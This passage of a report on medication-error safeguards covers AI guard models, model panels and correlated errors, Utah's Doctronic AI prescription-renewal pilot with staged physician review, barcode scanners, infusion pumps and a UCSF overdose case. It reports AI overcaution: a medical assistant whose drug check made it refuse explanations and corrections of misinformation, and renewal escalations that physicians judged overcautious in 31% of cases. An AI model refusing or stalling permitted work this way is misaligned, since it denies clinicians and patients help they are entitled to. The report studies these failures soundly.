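The two programs had different weaknesses. The hospital's rules found none of the errors involving special populations, such as patients with kidney impairment or frail older people. Zhu and colleagues explain that information about these conditions is often in free-text notes, which the rules couldn't read. PharmGraph-Auditor found most of these errors, but it wrongly flagged saline used to flush IV lines because the package insert does not list that use. More than half of its alerts that a drug did not fit the diagnosis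 were false.

The researchers also tested the design on more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions that another language model had written to contradict package inserts. The full system found 95% of the errors. A model that read the whole insert at once found 76%, and one with no reference material found 52%. The 95% figure is probably too high for a hospital, since the system found only 70% of the errors in real cases, and errors written to contradict an insert are easier to find with a database built from inserts.

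The database can introduce errors of its own. Language models extracted its facts from documents, and in a test on 100 documents they missed about 14% to 15% of the facts that an expert had recorded. Between 12% and 18% of the facts they extracted were wrong. A hospital would have to correct these errors before using the database, because every check that relies on a wrong fact would repeat the error.

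### Guard models

A guard model checks whether another model's output is safe. Companies first built guard models to block content that is usually harmful whoever receives it, such as instructions for violence. But the safety of a prescription depends on the patient, since ibuprofen may be fine for one person and dangerous for another who takes warfarin.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models take the patient into account. A language model wrote the 5,001 test scenarios, which involve 87 common drugs and each include a prescription and a patient profile. About half the safe prescriptions looked risky. The table compares four models before and after training, on 11 drugs absent from the training data.

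| Model | Unsafe prescriptions caught, before training | Safe prescriptions flagged, before | Unsafe caught, after | Safe flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 83.2% | 15.0% | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 92.3% | 38.6% | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 (guard) | 97.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% | 8.9% |
| WildGuard (guard) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 14.6% |

Before training, the guard models were almost useless because WildGuard approved nearly everything and Llama Guard 2 rejected nearly everything. Medical knowledge alone didn't solve the problem either. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of untrained models, so they made little use of it.

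The training taught the models to write out a check for each type of risk, citing the patient's details before deciding whether to raise a flag. This reduced false alarms for most models. Neither supplying a ready-made check in the prompt nor extra training without the written checks had the same effect.

More than half of the benchmark's prescriptions were unsafe, compared with 500 wrong orders in 10,000 in the illustrative pharmacy. There, the trained Qwen model would catch 480 wrong orders and miss 20, but it would also flag 684 correct ones, so 59% of its alarms would still be false.

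Even that assumes the model does as well on real orders. The profiles were clean tables with 20 fields, and medical students checked only about 10% of the scenarios. When Khosravi and colleagues tried their models on real patient data, only 27% to 41% of the risk categories the models flagged were correct, though the reference labels were also unreliable. The researchers call the models prototypes that need a physician's oversight.

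*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader guard model that judges medical answers for safety, legal compliance and ethics, and can search for evidence. In one example, an answer justifies a statin by citing a guideline that doesn't apply because the patient's cholesterol is too high, though the statin itself may still be right. A guard model that could reliably spot such errors would help with tools such as OpenEvidence, which cite real papers but sometimes misapply them.

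LingSante's largest version had a mean F1 score of 87.4% across 11 sets of test questions. A hospital can't tell from this score how many missed dangers and how many false alarms to expect. The questions also covered much more than prescriptions.

LingSante labels an answer "unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. If the software blocks every "unsafe" answer, a missing test result could delay an insulin dose, so this approach is less fail-safe than it seems. PharmGraph-Auditor's separate list of information gaps is more useful here, because the clinician can see that a kidney test is needed instead of looking for a mistake in the order.

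### Models that review other models

A reviewing model can correct an answer as well as reject it, so it can add what the first answer left out. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. The researchers tested three arrangements on their benchmark, NOHARM: a model reviewed its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or several models answered separately and another combined their answers.

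Wu and colleagues found that these teams did not always do better than the best single model. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly arranged team could do worse. A weak reviewer may delete good advice or add bad advice. A hospital that uses its best model to write answers and a cheaper one to review them may therefore get better results by swapping the two.

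Teams of models from different companies also did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models in a mixed team make partly different errors, so one can catch what another misses. The result fits that explanation but does not measure how much the models' errors overlap, and a mixed team might also do better because one of its models has better medical knowledge.

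Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the overlap more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They evaluated more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

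The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. If a pharmacy asked two models for a dose and raised an alarm when their answers differed, the alarm would stay silent whenever both gave the same wrong dose. At that rate of agreement, this would happen in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. The tests did not involve prescribing, so the figure for doses could be higher or lower.

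The finding about accurate models is a problem for hospitals, which will want to pair the two best models available. These may make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are more likely to overlap. Knight and Leveson similarly found that separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs.

Models on a panel may also disagree when they give scores instead of answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a panel that made 99,715 judgements of harm on 2,849 medical answers, or 35 for each answer. It also cites a finding by Nasser that different models hardly agreed on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. Their agreement was 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

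If one model's 7 means the same as another's 4, an average score depends heavily on which models are on the panel. Low agreement also doesn't show that the models catch different errors. Two models might rate an answer's harm differently and still both miss the same drug interaction. A better design would have the panel vote on a specific question, such as whether the patient's kidneys can clear the proposed dose.

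### Safeguards that cause problems

Adding a safeguard can make a system worse. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical assistant that their company built from several cooperating models. It includes a table of dangerous combinations of drugs and patient conditions, such as loperamide, which treats diarrhoea, for a patient with a fever. When asked to translate a leaflet recommending loperamide to such a patient, the assistant refuses or adds a warning in the leaflet's language.

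When the developers applied this check to every task, the assistant's score on a sample from HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark based on clinicians' conversations, fell by 13.8 points. The assistant had begun refusing to explain things or correct misinformation just because the request mentioned a drug. The developers then limited the check to tasks such as writing prescriptions and discharge instructions.

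The sample had only 50 cases, so the true drop could be much larger or smaller. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the standard error at about 2.3 points for the full 525 cases, which implies roughly 7 points for 50. Still, the reason for the drop is believable, and a hospital that applied a drug check too broadly could see the same kind of refusals.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, studied a phone app that reads a photograph of a prescription and suggests medication reminders. The test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, and one person wrote all the handwritten ones. Fixed rules and a check that rejected poor photographs cut wrong drug names from 45 to one without removing a correct name. But the app found only six of the 76 medications in the photographs, so it was safe mainly because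 it suggested so little.

One safeguard in Jayaraman's app was part of the reason it missed real drugs. The language model sometimes copied a made-up drug, ZolvaX, from the examples in its instructions. To prevent this, the app used a setting that made the model less likely to repeat earlier text, and a filter that removed the made-up names from the output. With the filter in place, the setting added no safety but still made the model miss real drugs. When Jayaraman switched the setting off, the app found 13 medications instead of six, and the number of wrong names stayed at one.

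Another safeguard replaced the model's dosing details with numbers printed near the drug's name. It corrected some mistakes, but its search extended into other drugs' lines. In one case it changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because metformin, on a nearby line, was taken twice a day. Across three versions of the app, this safeguard caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In a later version, limiting the search to the drug's own line cut dosing errors from 12 to three.

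A sound rule can become harmful when another part of the system improves. The app accepted a drug name only if it matched the text the phone had read. Once the phone could read more handwriting, the rule rejected the correct answer, nitrofurantoin, because the phone had misread it as "nitrofurantonin". A looser rule recovered some of these names but also let through one more garbled name.

Jayaraman recommends retesting each safeguard whenever another is added before or after it. The study is small, and its author chose several of the changes after seeing the results, so its numbers may not apply to other apps. The recommendation is still sensible, because testing each safeguard alone would have missed the conflict between the setting and the filter.

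### Which checks fail differently

A rule table and a language model are probably the most diverse pair of automatic checks. The table applies the same cut-off every time, but it misses an error if nobody wrote a rule for it or if the relevant information is only in a free-text note. A model can read the note, but it may fail to apply the cut-off or change its answer when the wording changes. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the model-based system found most of the errors in special populations and the hospital's rules found none. The MEDIC results also support it, because guardrails that combined a drug catalogue with a small extraction model blocked the prescriptions on which a much more heavily trained model made most of its errors.

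Learning from much of the same text makes two language models more alike. If that text rarely mentions an exception to a dosing rule, or often gets it wrong, both models may make the same mistake. Pairing models from different companies is better than pairing two copies of one model, but results from Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that this advantage shrinks as models become more accurate.

A clinician and a model may also complement each other. Wu and colleagues ran a trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. This benefit depends on physicians using the advice well, and physicians with AI help still scored lower than the leading models alone.

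A rule table and a model are more likely to make the same errors if a language model writes the table and nobody corrects it, or if both rely on the same incorrect patient weight. An absolute dose limit set by a pharmacist avoids both problems.

A hospital that already uses one language model should therefore probably add fixed limits for its most dangerous drugs before it adds a second model. Any second model should come from another company and produce its own answer before it receives the first model's. The hospital can record which of the first model's errors each check catches, and drop any check that rarely catches an error the others miss.

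## Escalation to a human and staged autonomy in prescription renewal

The checks described so far review advice that an AI system has already given. A system can also abstain from deciding cases it is likely to get wrong. Abstaining protects the patient only if someone else takes over, so designers pair it with escalation, which hands the case to a human.

Utah is testing AI prescription renewal, with physician review that decreases in stages. The safety of this approach depends on whether the AI escalates the right cases to a human and whether the early reviews can show how often it fails to.

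### When to hand over a case

The simplest trigger for escalation is a scope rule, a fixed limit on what the system may do. For example, the system might renew only listed drugs at an unchanged dose and send every other request to a physician.

Missing or conflicting data can also trigger escalation. Suppose the man with the clot has gone home, switched from enoxaparin injections to the anticoagulant tablet apixaban, and now wants a renewal. The software could escalate his request if it finds no recent kidney test, or if the dose on his bottle differs from the dose in the pharmacy's records. It can't respond to unreported facts, such as a nosebleed he forgot to mention.

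Some requests satisfy every rule but are still difficult. To catch these, a designer can have the model score its confidence in each decision and escalate when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the system's coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, and should also lower the error rate on those cases. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 renewal requests. The model would decide 50 of them wrongly if it handled them all.

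| Minimum confidence to act alone | Requests handled alone (coverage) | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate on requests handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 50 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 900 (90%) | 27 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 700 (70%) | 7 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 400 (40%) | 2 | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% sends physicians 200 more requests and removes 20 errors from those the model handles, or one for every ten requests sent. Raising it again to 95% sends them another 300 requests and removes only five more errors, or one for every 60. Physicians would also miss some of the errors that reach them, and probably more if the extra work made them rush.

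The right threshold also depends on how much harm a delay would do. For a drug such as apixaban, escalation needs a deadline, so that a physician answers before the tablets run out.

### Why confidence is an unreliable trigger

The threshold works in the table because the model is less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, it would still make errors on 5% of the requests left to it, or 35 out of 700, and physicians would have taken on 300 requests chosen more or less at random.

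Something similar happened in Amazon Pharmacy's tests of MEDIC, where a rival model's confidence scores were not useful for catching most of its errors. That model dates from 2024 and performed a narrow task, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a hospital should test how well confidence scores predict errors on its own cases before relying on a threshold.

There is particular reason to doubt a confidence percentage that a language model includes in its answer. The model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer, so 90% confidence does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such answers are right. Even a well-founded score reflects only the information the model has. For example, a high score for continuing a drug might be right for a patient with healthy kidneys but wrong for one whose last kidney test is a year old and whose kidney function has since declined.

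A designer could instead run the same case several times and escalate if the answers vary, as the University of Michigan's pill-checking software repeated each prediction 50 times. This would reveal unstable answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Scope rules and checks for missing data make a better first safeguard because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

### Utah's renewal pilot

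Doctronic is a US company that runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets its terms for renewing prescriptions in Utah. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company while it follows the agreement.

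The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Insulin and enoxaparin are therefore excluded, but apixaban is on the list.

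The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is not strict. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians normally adjust using blood tests. The memorandum also proposes requiring blood tests for patients who renew apixaban or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and queries Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests.

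The AI must also escalate if it detects conflicting information, signs of a complication, or clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. However, if the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support instead of escalating to a physician. A patient with two apixaban tablets left would then need to find another prescriber quickly.

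A pharmacist still dispenses every renewal. The agreement requires a label showing that the prescription came from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer any doubtful prescription to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist can also add information that the AI lacks. Drug Topics (2026) reports the argument that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's AI, can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. But the agreement doesn't require this measurement.

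The physician who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors, though it sends its renewal data to Surescripts.

### From full review to spot checks

The agreement reduces physician review of the AI's renewals in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
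| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some news reports describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement requires. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would total 2,250 across the nine classes on the original drug list. The agreement requires only 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 per listed drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than the agreement's review of every case.

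Physicians can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy only in the first phase. In the second, they may still reach the patient before much harm occurs. In the third, a 10% random sample would miss nine in ten bad renewals, and a monthly review might find the others only after the patient had taken the drug for weeks. The sample can show whether the AI is getting worse, but most patients would have to rely on the AI's own escalation, Doctronic's automated monitoring and the pharmacist.

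The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. State officials have since added that the company must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

The pilot has moved slowly. In July 2026 the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The 12-month agreement was due to end on 24 October unless the state granted the one permitted extension, which can last up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the program and dropped two drugs,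 but did not mention an extension.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

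For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following counts.

| | Physician content to renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

The AI escalated 193 (75%) of the 258 cases in which physicians wanted more information. Without physician review, the other 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. The agreement rate was higher, at 91%, because most requests were straightforward.

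The state's data sheet, as quoted in the economics blog post *Doc in a Box* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), also gives a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians agreeing with the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the recommendations.

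The rise from 91% to 97% also means that second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. Both findings are mildly reassuring about the AI, but they also suggest that a single physician's verdict is an unreliable standard.

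None of these figures is an error rate, because physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the man with the clot about his kidneys, or he didn't know that they had got worse, the AI and the physician could both approve an unsafe renewal. This is a common-cause failure, and a second physician reading the same file would probably miss the danger too.

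The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians and were checking a recommendation the AI had already made, so automation bias could have affected their reviews. But a physician's request for another test doesn't show that the renewal would have hurt anyone. Doctronic rated the risk in early disagreements as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. No one had reported a serious safety incident by then, though hospital studies suggest that voluntary reports miss nearly all medication errors.

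In a better test, outside physicians who hadn't seen the AI's decisions would review a random sample of requests. They would interview the patients again, read their full health records and decide for themselves. Researchers would then follow the patients to see who came to harm. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could include some of these steps.

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

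Even perfect reviewers would learn little about rare errors from 250 cases. If each renewal has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, the chance that *n* renewals contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no serious errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Reviewed cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
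|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The table counts one renewal per patient. After 250 renewals with no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals with no serious errors. At the third phase's highest sampling rate of 10%, the AI would issue about 300,000 renewals before physicians had reviewed 30,000.

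The upper bound is much higher for the most dangerous drugs, the class that includes anticoagulants. Only five of the 192 drugs are in this class, so if patients were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the first 250 would be taking one. If all seven cases were clean, the upper bound would be about 35%, using the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class, as Politico described, would lower the bound for this class to 1.2%.

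These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%. More reviews of the same kind would not reveal errors that leave no trace in the information the AI collects.

A single serious error among the 250 would raise the upper bound to about 1.9%. The state would then have to decide whether to stop, narrow the drug list or extend the full review, and it would be better to set a rule for that decision before seeing the results.

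### Objections and the state's reply

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

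The next day, state officials refused to suspend the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI does a full assessment, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. Their main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, but this addresses the board's concern only during the first phase.

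The state's later memorandum makes a stronger case by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. A covering physician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The board's ideal of a fresh assessment at every refill is therefore stricter than the care many patients get. Delay is also risky, since published estimates link about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

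But the memorandum also acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Surescripts records what a pharmacy dispensed, and may still show a prescription as active after a physician has stopped the drug. A full health record might show that the drug was stopped, and might also show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy. Such changes matter most in the chronic diseases the pilot covers.

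The office still decided not to require access to the record, partly because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they decline. It also argued that physicians already review every renewal in the first phase. That will no longer be true when the second phase begins, so the state should reconsider the decision before then.

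Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel all raise the risk of bleeding, so the memorandum proposes asking patients about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The memorandum also proposes current blood tests and a physician visit at about 90 days. These rules would suit the man with the clot because they don't depend on the AI noticing that his case is unusual. The memorandum doesn't name ticagrelor, a similar drug on the original list, which illustrates how easily a fixed rule can leave something out. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

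Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but raises different objections in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). One is that there was little evidence before launch that the system worked. Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care visits, and the company ran the study. Mello also criticises the lack of plans to evaluate the pilot independently or publish the results, and notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

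The state has since acted on much of this. It published the five-month results, began the independent evaluation and proposed removing the clause that denied liability for malpractice. It also lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

Two of her concerns are harder to resolve. Physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may find other problems during the visit. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, but gives no number. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, because the system had been overcautious in escalating cases, the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would lower the threshold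 for acting alone. Approvals from the earlier version would be weak evidence about the new one, so physicians should review a fresh set of cases.

Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. One of them, August AI, will also renew prescriptions. Physicians will review refills before they are issued at first and retrospectively later, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Another pilot, Nolla Health, can issue first prescriptions for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician reviews prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance. Even if that review finds no serious errors, by the rule of three the serious error rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for a cream whose usual side effects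 are redness and peeling, but would not be for an anticoagulant.

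## Barcode scanning, infusion pumps and errors shared by every check

In Utah's pilot, a pharmacist is the last professional to see a prescription before the patient takes the drug home. In a hospital, a nurse usually gives the drug, and two machines can check it at the bedside. A barcode scanner compares the drug and the patient with the order. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, compares that rate with limits the hospital has chosen.

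Without such equipment, errors made during administration usually reach the patient. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites estimates that 34% of adverse drug events in hospitals occur at this stage, and that staff catch less than 2% of them before the patient receives the drug.

### Scanning the drug and the wristband

The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software looks for a matching order. It warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. For the man with the clot, it should catch a syringe of the wrong strength or one meant for another patient.

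The tablet paper also cites a study in which scanning and an electronic administration record cut errors other than wrong times by 41% and potential adverse drug events by 51%. Four systematic reviews cited in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* are less conclusive. They suggest that scanning may reduce wrong doses, drugs, patients and routes but has little effect on wrong times. Results varied considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals set up and use the scanners differently.

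One likely benefit of barcode scanning is that nurses check patients' identities more often. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital, one with scanners and one without. Nurses identified the patient 74% of the time on the ward without scanners and more often on the ward with them. Drug rounds took no longer with scanners.

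Barcode scanning doesn't protect patients if nurses work around it. *Conceptual Framework of the Impact of Health Technology on Healthcare System* lists torn barcodes, faulty scanners and dead batteries among the practical obstacles. A nurse facing one of these might instead scan a spare copy of the wristband at the nurses' station. The screen would then show a match, although nobody had checked the person in the bed. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) considered workarounds common enough to plan a study of them in four Dutch hospitals. However, *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care* found little evidence of workarounds in care homes that used a scanning system designed for such homes.

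### Limits in the infusion pump

The man's kidneys are failing, so his physician might replace enoxaparin with heparin, an anticoagulant that a pump can deliver continuously. A common starting rate is 18 units per kilogram per hour, which for him would be 1,440 units an hour.

The nurse selects heparin from the pump's drug library, a list of drugs with acceptable concentrations and doses, and enters the rate. If the rate breaks a soft limit, the nurse can confirm it and continue. If it breaks a hard limit, the pump won't start. If the hospital has set a soft limit of 2,500 units an hour and a hard limit of 4,000, the pump won't start when a nurse types 14,400 by mistake, but it will accept a mistaken 1,640 because that rate is below both limits.

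If the record wrongly gives the man's weight as 176 kg, the order will be for 3,168 units an hour, which exceeds only the soft limit. A nurse who sees the warning will probably compare the pump with the order, find that they agree and override the warning.

Estimates of how many errors pumps prevent vary widely. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites one study with an 80% reduction in infusion errors and an adult intensive care unit where the pumps prevented 1,136 errors in two years, 74 of them among the most serious. But a hospital-wide study by Husch and colleagues, described in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, found 37 wrong-rate errors and 14 wrong-drug errors, and estimated that pumps with drug libraries would have prevented only one of them.

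These findings don't necessarily conflict, because pumps can stop many errors and still miss many more. Husch and colleagues assessed stand-alone pumps, which can't identify what is in the bag or check the rate against the physician's order. Most of the wrong rates were probably also within the pumps' limits.

Hospitals can link the pump to the barcode scanner and the electronic order, which should catch more of these errors. But if the order supplies the rate automatically, a wrong order is passed to the pump, and only the library's limits can stop it.

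Nurses can also bypass the drug library. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, they ran 11–16% of infusions without it, partly because it lacked many of the fluids the unit used. Pumps usually record how often staff override each type of limit, so a hospital can look for limits that nurses routinely dismiss.

A hospital can also test its pump limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reports tests on pumps programmed for two imaginary newborns, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The test cases included rates two, five and ten times too high, and mix-ups between the rates of different drugs.

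### A camera that recognises vials

In an operating room, the anesthesia provider often draws up a drug and injects it within minutes, and in an emergency may forget to scan it. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere have built an AI system that uses a camera on the provider's head to identify the vial and the syringe. It is meant to warn the provider if the two don't match.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Develop First AI-Enabled Wearable Camera To Detect Drug Errors* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a vial swap, the provider fills a syringe from the wrong vial or mislabels the syringe. In a syringe swap, the provider picks up the wrong syringe, even though it is labeled correctly. The published accuracy figures cover only vial swaps.

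The team filmed 13 anesthesia providers in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals over 55 days. They couldn't make deliberate mistakes with real patients, so they staged errors in a simulated operating room, according to NBC DFW. University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* reports 418 drug draws, a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 98.8%.

The 99.6% and 98.8% figures may be the wrong way round. In *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection*, Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues (2026) report 253 correct draws and 165 swaps, 418 in total. No whole number of swaps out of 165 gives 99.6%, but 252 of the 253 correct draws does, and 163 of the 165 swaps gives 98.8%. If the figures are reversed, the system missed two swaps and raised one false alarm.

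The order of the figures matters more for false alarms than for missed swaps. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a swap. In 10,000 draws, the system would catch nearly all ten swaps either way. With the figures as published, it would raise about 120 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 would indicate a real swap. With the figures reversed, it would raise about 40 false alarms, and about one alarm in five would indicate a real swap.

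Even a very accurate camera may misidentify the same drugs as the clinician. The system relies on cues such as the size and shape of the vial, the colour of its cap and the size of the print, rather than the words on the label. Two drugs in similar vials could therefore confuse both the camera and a hurried clinician, but not a barcode scanner.

No clinical trial has shown that the camera prevents errors. TrialX's *Smart Eyewear to Automatically Detect Drug Delivery Events*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes a University of Washington study that was still recruiting in May 2026. The study records video to train the software and doesn't test warnings. NBC DFW reported that the team had not decided how to deliver the warnings and that the device still needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

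Nsumba and colleagues tried a version costing about $100 in eight surgical sessions at a Ugandan hospital. Clinicians found it comfortable, but its small computer took 12 to 26 seconds to analyse each frame, so a clinician could inject the drug before the analysis finished. The researchers did not measure whether it prevented errors.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

Scanners and cameras mostly check that a drug matches an order or a label. They can't detect when a physician has ordered the wrong dose, as staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital learned in July 2013.

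HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) describes a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra to prevent infections. He should have received one tablet, but a nurse gave him 38½. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, later reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

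The first order was almost right. According to Isegoria, a blog that quotes Wachter's account, the physician ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg. The standard tablet contains 160 mg. Hospital policy did not let the pharmacist approve an order that differed from the tablet's dose by more than 5%, so the physician had to re-enter the order.

This time the physician entered 160, meaning milligrams, but the system treated it as milligrams per kilogram. Judging from the first order, the boy weighed 38.6 kg, so the new dose came to 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets, nearly 40 times the intended amount. The rule that led to this error was meant to prevent a discrepancy of about a fifth.

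The record system had alerts for such doses, but clinicians often overrode them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). The pharmacist, who had just sent the order back over a small discrepancy, then approved it. He was probably expecting to see 160, which is the number he saw.

A robot packed exactly the tablets the order required. The number surprised the nurse, but the barcode scan confirmed that it matched the order. She unwrapped all the tablets, and the boy swallowed them. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she later told Wachter she had thought "what a good kid he is" as he took them.

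| Check | What it relied on | Why the overdose passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | Usual dose range | Clinicians often overrode alerts |
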